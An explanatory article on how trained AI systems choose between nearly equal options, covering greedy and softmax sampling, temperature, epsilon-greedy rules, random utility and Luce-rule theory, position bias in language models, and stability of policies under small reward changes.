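# How Trained AI Systems Choose Between Nearly Equal Options

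## Sampled and greedy choice: the basic terms

An AI system choosing among several options usually computes a score for each one, then applies a fixed rule to turn the scores into a choice. A *greedy* rule always takes the option with the highest score. A *sampled* rule converts the scores into probabilities and draws one option at random according to them. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models that write text or operate software mostly use one of these rules or a mixture of them. The two rules nearly always pick the same option when one score is far above the rest. When the top two scores are nearly equal, the greedy rule still takes the same option every time, while the sampled rule picks either one with nearly equal probability.

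### Where the scores come from

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. A *value-based agent* does this by estimating how much reward will follow each action open to it. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines this "action value" as the expected total reward from taking the action in the current state and then following a given *policy*, the rule that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. In the simplest setting, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, the estimate can be each machine's average payout so far. The estimates are in units of reward, so a score of 1.00 is a forecast of 1.00 units.

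A *policy network* outputs one number per action without forecasting reward. Training raises or lowers these numbers according to the rewards that follow. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call them "preferences", a technical term with no psychological meaning. Machado says in a University of Alberta lecture that a preference has no further meaning in terms of reward. Only the differences between preferences affect the agent's behaviour, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged.

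A language model has the same structure but far more options. Its options are *tokens*, the words and word fragments in a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The network turns the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers, for the last position in the text. It also has a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of these two vectors, which is large when they point the same way, plus a learned constant for that token. Machine-learning researchers call these raw scores *logits*, a term that also applies to the raw scores of a policy network. After picking a token, the system appends it to the text and computes all the scores again, so a single answer can take hundreds of choices.

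### From scores to an action

The usual rule for sampling is *softmax*. It makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a number τ, the *temperature*:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$. Dividing one probability by another gives the form that is most useful for near-equal options: the odds of option $a$ against option $b$ are $\exp(\Delta/\tau)$, where Δ is the gap between their two scores. Hydari and Iqbal work an example with a customer-support agent whose four possible next moves have logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (They treat each move as a single token, which real vocabularies seldom allow.)

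| Rule | Look up the order (2.5) | Escalate the case (1.35) | Ask for clarification (1.0) | Deny the request (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| Softmax, τ = 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most probable token, and higher ones spread it more evenly. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that at any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be as a continuation. Many systems therefore remove the less probable tokens before sampling. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

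Greedy choice, or *argmax*, is what softmax approaches as τ falls towards zero, with one exception that matters here. If two options tie exactly for first place, the limit of softmax is an even split between them. Software that implements greedy choice does something else. It breaks the tie by a fixed rule, typically, according to Hydari and Iqbal, by taking whichever option comes first in the list. (A user who sets "temperature 0" generally gets greedy code, since the formula itself would divide by zero.)

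*Epsilon-greedy* choice is a crude mix of the two approaches. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the top option, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the options, including the top one. With k options, the top option is therefore chosen with probability 1 − ε + ε/k and each other option with probability ε/k, in the notation of *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014). A close runner-up thus has the same chance of being chosen as a very poor option. The Max-Boltzmann rule, a variant in the survey by Amin and colleagues, avoids this by using softmax for the random part.

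*Entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ in bits, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. For two options, the maximum is one bit.

### Two options worth 1.00 and 0.98

Suppose a value-based agent has two actions, with estimated values of 1.00 and 0.98, and feeds those values straight into its choice rule.

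| Rule | Probability of the better option | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 50.5% | 1.00 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 55% | 0.99 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.01 | 88% | 0.53 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 |

Softmax choice depends on the ratio of the gap to the temperature. At τ = 0.1 the ratio is 0.2 and the choice is close to even. At τ = 0.001 the ratio would be 20, and the worse option would be chosen about twice in a billion draws. So two options are "nearly equal" only if the gap between them is small relative to something specific. A *near tie* is a gap no larger than the noise or disturbance that acts on it.

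Sampling at τ = 0.1, the agent takes the worse action 45% of the time and loses 0.02 each time, an average loss of only 0.009 per choice. If a bit more training lowers the first estimate from 1.00 to 0.97, the softmax agent's probability of choosing that action falls from 55% to about 48%, the greedy agent's from 100% to 0%, and the epsilon-greedy agent's from 95% to 5%. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes this as a theoretical weakness of epsilon-greedy selection, because an arbitrarily small change in the estimates can change the action probabilities dramatically if it changes which action has the highest estimate.

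### Value gaps and logit gaps

The example treated values as logits. That is correct for an agent that applies softmax to its value estimates, but generally not for policy networks and language models. The *value gap* between two options is the difference in their expected reward, or in some fitted measure of utility. The *logit gap* is the difference between the raw scores that the network gives them, so two options can be nearly tied by one measure but not by the other.

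Training can produce a large logit gap from a small value gap. With softmax over values, the estimates converge to the true values, which differ by a finite amount, so the probabilities settle strictly between 0 and 1. Preferences need not converge to particular values. *Policy Gradient Methods* explains that if the best policy is to take one action every time, training drives the preference for that action infinitely higher than the rest, as far as the network's form permits. In principle, an advantage of 0.02 could be enough to cause this, given long enough training.

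Accidents of training history can create a logit gap even between two equally good options. This can happen with "reinforcement comparison", an old bandit algorithm that Kuleshov and Precup test and describe as designed for options of very similar value. The algorithm keeps a preference for each slot machine and a running average of all rewards. After each play, it changes that machine's preference by a fixed fraction of the difference between the reward and the running average. Suppose two machines always pay exactly 1, the fraction is 0.3, and the running average starts at 0 and closes a tenth of its remaining distance to 1 on each play. The first play adds 0.3 to a preference, the second 0.27, and the third about 0.24, and the increments sum to 3 over the whole run. The machine played early receives the largest increments, so the algorithm then plays it more often. In an extreme run, one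 machine receives all the increments and ends with a logit gap of 3, and the algorithm chooses it 95% of the time although it is no better than the other. Later plays don't correct this because the running average has by then caught up with the rewards, which shrinks the updates to almost nothing.

Language models give similarly lopsided probabilities to identical options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between investment portfolios labelled A and B and to reply with the letter only. In 170 of the menus, both letters described the same portfolio. For models with public weights, the researchers read the logits directly. At τ = 1, Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B) gave its favoured letter an average probability of about 96%, compared with about 58% for Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B). The value gap was zero by construction, so the whole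 logit gap came from the label or its place in the list. This extra logit is a *position premium*. Six of the seven open-weight models favoured the option listed first.

Buchanan and Foster are right that the position effect has no economic consequence when the options are identical, since either letter yields the same portfolio. But their regression treats the effect as a constant that enters the logit gap on every menu, so it could outweigh a small but real difference in value.

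Apart from position effects, models differ in how much a difference in value changes their logits. The *choice scale*, κ, is the number of units of logit gap that one unit of value gap produces. Buchanan and Foster estimate it at 1.48 for Google's Gemma 4 (31B) and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B). A gap of one unit of fitted utility is therefore a fairly clear lead in Gemma's logits but nearly a tie in Llama's. At τ = 1, Gemma chooses the better portfolio with a probability of about 81%, and Llama with a probability of about 51%.

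What a system does can matter even when its probabilities are nearly even. Sutton and Barto's chapter describes an agent that walks along a short corridor of three positions that look identical to it. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, and the controls for left and right are swapped in the middle position. The best fixed probability of pressing "right" is about 0.59, and the walk then takes about 12 steps on average. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 needs more than 44 steps if it favours "right" and more than 82 if it favours "left". An agent that always pressed "right" would get stuck.

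### Where variation in choices comes from

A system given the same task twice may choose differently for any of several reasons. *Choice noise* is a catch-all term for variation that the value gap does not explain. Hydari and Iqbal sort its sources by where they enter the system, and three groups are enough here.

- **The sampling draw.** The software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per option, each as long as that option's probability, generates a number in the interval and takes the option whose stretch contains it. The generator is an ordinary deterministic program started from a seed. With the same seed, the same probabilities and the same sequence of draws, the "random" choice comes out the same. (Drawing from softmax is mathematically the same as adding random noise of a particular shape to each logit and taking the highest total, which makes it what economists call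 a random utility model.)
- **Changes in context.** A language model's logits depend on all the text it receives, and two runs of the "same" task often differ there. The options may come in another order, a search may return other documents, a database may have changed since yesterday. In that case the system has answered a slightly different question.
- **Numerical noise.** Computers round their arithmetic, and a server that processes many users' requests together may round differently from one moment to the next, which shifts the logits by tiny amounts.

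Greedy choice removes the variation that comes from the sampling draw, but not variation from other sources. Fixing the seed has the same limit, because it makes the draw repeatable but doesn't stop a web page or database record from changing between runs.

### Why near ties are common, and when they matter

Some ties are built into the task. On an empty noughts-and-crosses board the four corners are equivalent, because rotating the board turns any one into any other. A programming task usually has many correct solutions, and if the reward depends only on passing the tests, they all earn the same. In language, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count, and many sensible sentences have close paraphrases among them.

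Paraphrases also complicate greedy choice in language models. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* notes that greedy choice maximises the probability of the next token, not of the whole sequence. Suppose a model could approve a request with either of two opening words, at 30% each, or refuse it with a single opening word at 40%. Greedy choice refuses every time, although approval has a total probability of 60% and sampling would approve in about six runs out of ten.

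Whether a near tie matters depends on its consequences. Two wordings of the same answer may be interchangeable for the reader. Hydari and Iqbal contrast such differences in wording with differences in action, which can result from equally small differences in text when a language model operates software. A database query for customers whose status is "active" and one for customers whose status is "active" or "pending" differ by a few tokens but return different sets of customers. Each choice also becomes part of the context for the next, so two runs that diverge at a near tie may then open different files, call different tools and produce different results.

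Equal reward doesn't guarantee equal consequences either. Two bug fixes that pass the same tests may differ in how easy they are to maintain, which the tests didn't measure. Choosing between tied options can also be harmless once but matter when repeated. If a purchasing system picks between two equally good suppliers, no single order is a mistake, but a position premium like Ministral's would give one supplier about 96% of the orders under sampling and all of them under greedy choice.

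## Theory: what different choice rules predict near a tie

Softmax sampling is a *random utility model*, equivalent to adding independent random noise to each option's logit and choosing the option with the highest total. Economists and psychologists developed such models to describe human choice, and most of what follows about near ties comes from their work.

### Softmax as greedy choice with noise

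The noise has to follow the *Gumbel* distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. A standard Gumbel number falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. If each option gets the total $z_i + \tau g_i$, where $z_i$ is its logit and $g_i$ is a fresh Gumbel number, then the probability that option $i$ has the highest total is its softmax probability at temperature $\tau$. The temperature is therefore the scale of the noise. Buchanan and Foster state this as a proposition about language models and identify it with the model that the economist Daniel McFadden set out in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

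The proof takes one integral, which *SofT-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training language models, sets out in a few lines. Let τ = 1 and write $w_i = \exp(z_i)$. Suppose option $a$'s noise comes out as $g$. A rival $i$ loses to $a$ if its own noise is below $g + z_a - z_i$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-g}\,w_i/w_a)$. The noises are independent, so the probability that every rival loses is the product of these terms, and their exponents add. Averaging over $g$, whose density is $e^{-g}\exp(-e^{-g})$, and substituting $t = e^{-g}$ gives

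$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-tS}\,dt = \frac{1}{S} = \frac{w_a}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad S = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{w_a}.$$

Some software samples this way. The algorithm in *FlashSampling* (2026) goes through the vocabulary, adds Gumbel noise to each logit, and keeps only the largest total so far. Its draws follow softmax exactly, even though it never computes a probability.

### The shape of the curve at a tie

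With two options, only the difference between the two noises matters. The difference of two Gumbel numbers follows a logistic distribution, as Germán Rodríguez notes in his account of these models, so the choice curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta/\tau)} \approx \frac12 + \frac{\Delta}{4\tau},$$

where Δ is the logit gap. The approximation is the tangent at the tie, where the slope is 1/(4τ). The first term it leaves out is $-(\Delta/\tau)^3/48$, which is tiny for small gaps. At Δ/τ = 0.2, the case of the options worth 1.00 and 0.98 at τ = 0.1, the tangent gives 55.0% and the exact figure is 54.98%. At Δ/τ = 1 it gives 75% against an exact 73.1%. By Δ/τ = 2 it is useless, since it gives 100% and the true figure is 88%.

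Other kinds of noise produce other curves. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed normal noise in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He supposed that a person's impression of the same object varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person reports whichever of two objects makes the stronger impression at the time. The proportion of judgments in favour of one object then gives the distance between the two on a psychological scale, measured in units of the noise. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* calls the simplest version Case V. In this version, every object has the same spread σ. If the noises are also independent, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, so $p = \Phi(\Delta/(\sigma\sqrt2))$, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

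The slope of this curve at the tie is 1/(2σ√π). It equals the slope of softmax at temperature τ, 1/(4τ), when the normal noise on each option has standard deviation σ = 2τ/√π, or about 1.13τ.

A chooser can also randomise without any noise in its scores. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies an agent that picks its choice probabilities to maximise expected utility minus a penalty $c(p)$ for each option, where the total penalty is lower for more even choices. If $c(p) = \tau p \ln p$, the total penalty is minus τ times the entropy, and the best probabilities are softmax. If the penalty is quadratic, $c(p) = \tau p^2$, as some economists have assumed, the two-option choice curve is exactly the straight line 1/2 + Δ/(4τ) until it reaches 100% at Δ = 2τ and stays there.

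The table gives the probability of the better of two options under each rule.

| Rule | Δ = 0.2τ | Δ = τ | Δ = 2τ | Δ = 4τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (Gumbel noise of scale τ) | 55.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Normal noise, σ = 1.13τ | 55.0% | 73.5% | 89.5% | 99.4% |
| Quadratic cost | 55.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Epsilon-greedy is easy to recognise by its jump from 5% to 95% at the tie. The other three rules give nearly identical choice probabilities near the tie, so data from that region alone cannot distinguish them. Even with both noise scales known in advance, distinguishing softmax from matched normal noise would take hundreds of millions of draws at a gap of 0.2τ and tens of thousands at a gap of τ. The difference is clearer in the tails, where at a gap of 4τ softmax picks the worse option 1.8% of the time and normal noise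 picks it 0.6% of the time.

### What choices alone can reveal

An experimenter often knows the value gap, such as a difference in payout, but otherwise sees only the choices. The logit gap is the choice scale κ times the value gap, so the odds are exp(κ × value gap / τ). Doubling both κ and τ leaves every probability unchanged, so choices alone identify the ratio κ/τ but not κ and τ separately. For example, κ is estimated at 1.48 for Gemma and 0.039 for Llama. If both models could answer only A or B and neither had a position premium, Gemma at τ = 38 would choose each option with about the same probability as Llama at τ = 1.

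Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem in open-weight models by reading the logits before any division by τ. For closed models they have only sampled answers, but they can still report κ because they set the temperature to 1.

Reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) points out that multiplying every reward and the temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so no temperature is "right" until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. ("Boltzmann" is another name for the softmax rule.) Pitis applies this to training language models with a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those it started with. Only the ratio of the reward scale to the penalty's weight matters, so tuning both is redundant.

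A system can show smooth choice probabilities without sampling. A greedy system does so if its context differs a little on every run, because its logit gap then varies around some average Δ and it takes the better option whenever the gap is positive. If the gap varies normally with a standard deviation of 1.6τ, the choice frequencies over many runs follow the normal-noise row of the table. If the variation is logistic with scale τ, they match softmax exactly.

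McFadden (1976) similarly observes in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that one person whose tastes fluctuate from moment to moment produces the same choice frequencies as a population whose members each have fixed tastes and choose once. An experimenter can separate the two explanations in a machine only by repeating one context exactly. The greedy system then gives the same answer each time, apart from numerical noise, while the sampled system's answers still vary between the options.

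### One leader against many rivals

Under softmax, the probability of choosing the top-scoring option depends on the number of rivals as well as the size of its lead. An option that leads by 2τ is chosen 88% of the time against a single rival. Against nineteen rivals with equal scores, its probability falls to e²/(e² + 19), or 28%. It is still the most probable single option, since each rival has a probability under 4%, but together the rivals are chosen 72% of the time.

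The drop is this large because the largest of $n$ independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ has the same distribution, shifted up by τ ln $n$, as *$k$NN Attention Demystified* (2024) records. Nineteen equal rivals therefore act as one rival whose score is 2.94τ higher, and a lead of 2τ becomes a deficit of 0.94τ. An option needs a lead of τ ln $n$ over $n$ equal rivals to win half the time, which is almost 11τ if the rivals are 50,000 equally scored tokens.

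Top-k and top-p sampling discard the least probable tokens partly for this reason. Discarding them leaves the odds among the remaining tokens unchanged. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) describes the equivalent property of the Gumbel-max trick, which works on any subset of the options without recomputing their weights.

With twenty options, normal noise favors the leader more than softmax does, even with its slope matched to softmax at a two-way tie. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that no closed formula exists for normal noise with many options, but numerical integration puts the leader's chance against nineteen rivals at about 48%, compared with 28% under softmax. The chance is higher because the normal distribution's thinner upper tail makes it rarer for one of the nineteen to get a very large boost. With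 the quadratic cost, the leader wins every time, although nobody could tell the three rules apart near a two-way tie.

### Duplicates and the independence of irrelevant alternatives

Suppose a system scores two options equally and picks each half the time, and someone then adds an exact copy of the first. Softmax now gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the second option's share falls from one half to one third even though the copy adds no real alternative.

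In McFadden's version, people are evenly split between a bicycle and a pony. If a second bicycle becomes available that differs only in colour and trim, the pony should keep roughly half of the choices and each bicycle should get about a quarter.

Softmax can't produce that pattern because it satisfies the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom of choice in 1959. In the notation of Fudenberg and colleagues, with P(x|A) for the probability of choosing x from menu A, it requires

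$$\frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(y \mid A)} = \frac{P(x \mid B)}{P(y \mid B)}$$

for any two menus A and B that both contain x and y. As McFadden explains, the axiom implies that each option has a fixed positive weight and that its probability is its weight divided by the total weight on the menu. This is *Luce's rule*, and softmax is Luce's rule with weights exp(z/τ). In the example, the odds between pony and first bicycle must stay even, and so must those between the two bicycles, which forces one third each. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and the best-known version of it uses a red bus and a blue bus.

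McFadden reports that when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the model follows Luce's rule, and so satisfies IIA, only if that distribution is Gumbel. (He calls it "Weibull", a name that now usually refers to a different distribution.) Pitis credits John Yellott with a 1977 version of this result and adds the condition that there are at least three options.

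The duplicate problem does not depend on Gumbel noise. Three options with equal scores and independent, identically distributed noise are each chosen a third of the time by symmetry, whatever the shape of the noise, so Thurstone's Case V fails in the same way. McFadden's general point is that no rule can handle duplicates if it uses only average scores and ignores which options resemble each other. Fudenberg and colleagues loosen IIA so that the odds may change from menu to menu but the ranking of the options by probability may not. Even that is too strict for the bicycle example, because the pony ties with one bicycle when only those two are offered but is more likely to be chosen than either bicycle when the second is added. A random utility model can reproduce this pattern if the two bicycles share most of their noise.

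Other common rules violate IIA without solving the duplicate problem. With ε = 0.1 and two options, an epsilon-greedy agent chooses the better one at odds of 19 to 1. Adding a third option that is better than both changes the odds between the original two to 1 to 1, because the agent now chooses either of them only when it picks at random. *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one plausible value for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest, also violates IIA. In Pitis's example, action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, each with equal probability. Action a wins three of the four combinations, so the odds are 3 to 1. If an action worth exactly 3 is added, a wins only two combinations and b still wins one, so the odds fall to 2 to 1.

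For language models, the obvious duplicates are paraphrases. Pitis imagines a model that chooses by softmax among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are rewordings of one answer. Together the ten get 91% of the probability, and the distinct response gets 9%. A remedy from economics, *nested logit*, sorts options into groups, chooses a group and then chooses within it. When all the options are equally good, a group of $n$ counts as $n^\lambda$ options, where λ is a parameter between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is ordinary softmax. At λ = 0.5 the ten paraphrases count as 3.2 options and get 76%, and as λ approaches 0 the split approaches 50/50. The formula doesn't determine which responses belong together, so someone has to decide that separately.

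The 91% share does no harm unless the split between options matters, as it does when a purchasing system divides its orders between suppliers and one of them is listed under ten names. If any good answer will do, the split doesn't matter.

When a language model chooses from a written menu, softmax guarantees IIA for tokens only within a fixed prompt. Adding an option to the menu changes the prompt, which changes all the logits. The odds between the old options can then change even though the sampling rule is still softmax, and Buchanan and Foster found that they do.

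### Pitis's derivation of softmax from axioms

Despite these failures, IIA has one practical advantage for agent design, which Pitis mentions. Engineers can add or remove actions without recalibrating the odds among the rest. Pitis's main result derives softmax from axioms about how an agent *should* choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people choose.

Expected utility theory stands in the way. It values a lottery at the average of its prizes, so a coin toss between options worth 1.00 and 0.98 is worth 0.99, and an agent should simply take the 1.00. Many reinforcement learning algorithms nevertheless add an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability over actions, which makes a menu worth more than the average of what the agent gets from it. Pitis resolves the conflict by applying the averaging rule only to chance events in the environment. Where the agent itself selects an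 action, he imposes four conditions:

- *Policy IIA*: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values.
- *Value IIA*: an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it, through the same function for every menu.
- *Policy monotonicity*: a better action has a higher probability.
- *Value monotonicity*: improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

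He assumes that the agent's preferences over fixed plans obey expected utility theory and stay consistent over time, and that future choice points enter the calculation like any other outcome. With at least three actions, the four conditions then hold if and only if the agent applies softmax to its action values $q_i$ at some temperature τ > 0 and values the menu at

$$V = \tau \ln \sum_i \exp(q_i/\tau) = \sum_i p_i q_i + \tau H(p),$$

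where $H(p)$ is the entropy in natural logarithms. (Values serve directly as logits here, so κ = 1.)

The first step of the proof shows why three actions are needed. By Policy IIA, the odds between two actions are some function ψ of their value difference. The odds of a against b, multiplied by the odds of b against c, must equal the odds of a against c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, and exponential odds give softmax. Thurstone's normal curve lacks the property. With the matched noise of 1.13τ, a value difference of τ gives pairwise odds of 2.77. Two such steps give a product of 7.66, but a difference of 2τ gives odds of 8.52. With only two actions, this condition doesn't arise, so any increasing choice curve that treats the two symmetrically is acceptable. This is another reason two-option experiments can't establish softmax.

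The second step produces the entropy bonus. Under value IIA, the value lost by removing an action is a function $f$ of its probability. A two-action menu is therefore worth $q_1 + f(p_2)$ when built up from the first action and $q_2 + f(p_1)$ when built up from the second. These must agree, so $f(p_1) - f(p_2) = q_1 - q_2$, which under softmax equals τ ln($p_1/p_2$). Many functions satisfy this condition, but in a three-action menu, adding the second and third actions in either order must also give the same total. The only solution is then $f(p) = -\tau\ln(1-p)$. Building a whole menu with this $f$ gives $V = q_i - \tau \ln p_i$ for every action $i$, and averaging over the agent's choice probabilities gives the expected value plus τ times the entropy.

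For the options worth 1.00 and 0.98 at τ = 0.1, the expected value of a draw is 0.991 and the bonus is 0.069, so the agent values the menu at 1.060, more than either option alone. The bonus is over three times the 0.02 gap between the options' values.

This second step depends mostly on Value IIA, which Pitis acknowledges is a strong assumption. In the duplicate problem, adding an exact copy of a single option worth 1.00 raises the menu's value to 1.069 at τ = 0.1, although the agent can do nothing that it couldn't do before. Anyone who thinks a copy adds no value has to reject the axiom or refuse to count the copy as a separate action.

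Rejecting Value IIA doesn't mean giving up softmax as a choice rule, since the first step of the proof doesn't use it. An agent could choose by softmax and value the menu at the plain average. This would violate Value IIA, because removing one of several equal actions doesn't change the average, whatever that action's probability was. *Mellowmax*, an existing alternative, also leads to softmax choice, but it averages the exponentials where Pitis's formula sums them. Copying a lone option then leaves the menu's value unchanged, but adding a poor option lowers it.

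Pitis offers two replacements for Value IIA. One requires that a small improvement in an action raise the menu's value in proportion to the action's probability. The other directly assumes that the agent maximises expected value minus a separate penalty for each action's probability, as in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues. He shows that either replacement, combined with his other assumptions, is equivalent to the original set, so the two offer different intuitions for the same commitment but no independent support for it.

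The theorem also doesn't determine the temperature τ, and Pitis proves that raising it never increases the reward the agent actually collects. The case for the bonus therefore depends on his premise that being able to choose is valuable in itself.

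## Theory: how small changes in value move greedy and sampled policies

Pitis's axioms do not specify the temperature. One reason to set it above zero is stability, because the temperature determines how much an agent's choices change when the underlying values change slightly.

When the option worth 1.00 in the earlier example fell to 0.97, the greedy agent switched completely to the one worth 0.98, but the best available value fell by only 0.02. The best value can never change by more than the largest change in any single option's value. When options are tied, however, an arbitrarily small change in their values determines which one is best.

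### From rewards to optimal values

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, extends this contrast to agents that act over many steps. Such an agent usually discounts later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where γ is below 1. The optimal value of action $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards:

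$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Suppose a designer changes the reward function by at most ε anywhere, and let $D$ be the largest resulting change in any optimal value. The immediate reward contributes at most ε to $D$. Future value, discounted by γ, contributes at most γ$D$, because the maximum of a set of numbers can't change by more than the largest change among them. So $D \le \varepsilon + \gamma D$, which gives $D \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

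At γ = 0.99 the factor is 100, so a reward change of 0.001 can move each action's value by 0.1. If one action gains 0.1 and the other loses 0.1, a gap of up to 0.2 can reverse. This worst case requires the two actions to lead to separate futures, with rewards 0.001 higher at every step of one and 0.001 lower at every step of the other. Adding 0.001 to every reward in an endless task would raise all values by 0.1 and change no decision. If a typical step earns 1, the values are around 100, so two actions 0.2 apart were already nearly equal.

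When a language model receives one reward at the end of its answer, changing that reward by ε changes the values by at most ε, however long the answer is. The factor of 100 therefore doesn't apply. Xu's bound still holds, but it is very loose.

### The jump at a tie

The *argmax set* is the set of actions that share the highest value in a state. Xu shows that a sufficiently small change in reward can remove actions from this set but can't add one that was clearly worse. If one action has a value more than 2ε/(1−γ) above every other action's, a reward change of ε leaves the greedy choice unchanged. With a finite list of actions, a greedy policy therefore stays fixed as rewards change until two actions tie, and then changes abruptly.

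Xu proves the jump by working backwards from values to rewards. Suppose actions $a$ and $b$ tie in some state and the agent takes $a$. Xu adds ε to the value of $b$ in that state and leaves the values of the other tied actions unchanged. Rearranging the equation above gives the reward function that produces these new values, and it differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, there are reward functions as close as we like to the original under which $b$ is the only best action.

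Splitting exact ties evenly doesn't remove the jump. If $m$ actions tie and each has probability 1/$m$, the same tiny change gives one of them all the probability. Xu measures the shift by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of actions. Here the distance is ($m$ − 1)/$m$, which is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten.

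The jump itself doesn't change the reward, because the tied actions are worth the same. Xu is concerned with what the reward leaves out. A grader that checks only the final answer gives a correct answer the same reward whether or not it follows the requested format. If the designer also cares about format, a policy can be optimal for the training reward but strictly worse than another by the designer's full standard. Designers can also use ties, since any length penalty, however small, makes only the shortest of the equally correct answers optimal.

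These results apply to exactly optimal policies, and real training stops well short of them. A length penalty of one millionth would change the optimum, but its effect on each update could easily be negligible compared with the noise of training. Xu acknowledges that the analysis is static and leaves out this noise.

### How fast softmax probabilities move

Softmax has no jump, and its derivative gives the speed at which the probabilities change. Taking logarithms, $\ln p_i = z_i/\tau - \ln\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $z_i$ gives $(1/p_i)\,\partial p_i/\partial z_i = (1-p_i)/\tau$, so

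$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{\tau} \le \frac{1}{4\tau}.$$

The probability $p_i$ is most sensitive to its score at $p_i$ = 1/2, which is a tie when there are two options. At a probability of 99%, the same small change in score has about 1/25 of the effect. If the scores are a network's logits rather than values, the sensitivity to value is κ times as large, where κ is the choice scale.

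*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) bounds how much the probabilities can change when all the scores change at once. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Nair proves that the smallest such multiple for softmax is 1/(2τ), for any number of options and every distance measure in a standard family. Many papers had assumed 1/τ, often citing *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017), and one had claimed 1/4 at τ = 1. Even with two options, 1/4 is too small, because raising one score and lowering the other by the same small amount widens the gap twice as much as raising one score alone.

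Sensitivity matters particularly when agents' choices change the values they are choosing between. If every driver takes whichever of two roads was emptier yesterday, they all switch every day. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) analyses large populations of agents that respond to one another. With softmax choice and a high enough temperature, each round of responses is smaller than the change that prompted it, so the population's behaviour stabilises.

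### Xu's theorem on entropy regularisation

Xu applies the same property to an agent that receives an entropy bonus, τ times the entropy of its choice, at every step. Its optimal policy is softmax at temperature τ over action values that include the later bonuses. The proof that this policy changes continuously with the reward has two parts. The formula τ ln Σ exp($q_i$/τ) replaces the maximum in the value equation, and like the maximum it never moves further than the value that moves most, so the bound of ε/(1−γ) on changes in value still holds. Softmax then turns a change of $D$ in the values into a total variation shift of at most $D$/(2τ). Together these give

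$$\text{shift in policy} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}.$$

How much protection this offers depends on τ. Suppose, again with γ = 0.99, that a reward change of 0.001 turns a 0.1 deficit for action $a$ into a 0.1 lead.

| τ | Xu's limit on the shift | Probability of $a$ before | Probability of $a$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 50 points | 26.9% | 73.1% |
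| 0.01 | no limit (the formula gives 500) | 0.005% | 99.995% |

At τ = 0.01 the policy is continuous in the mathematical sense and still reverses almost completely.

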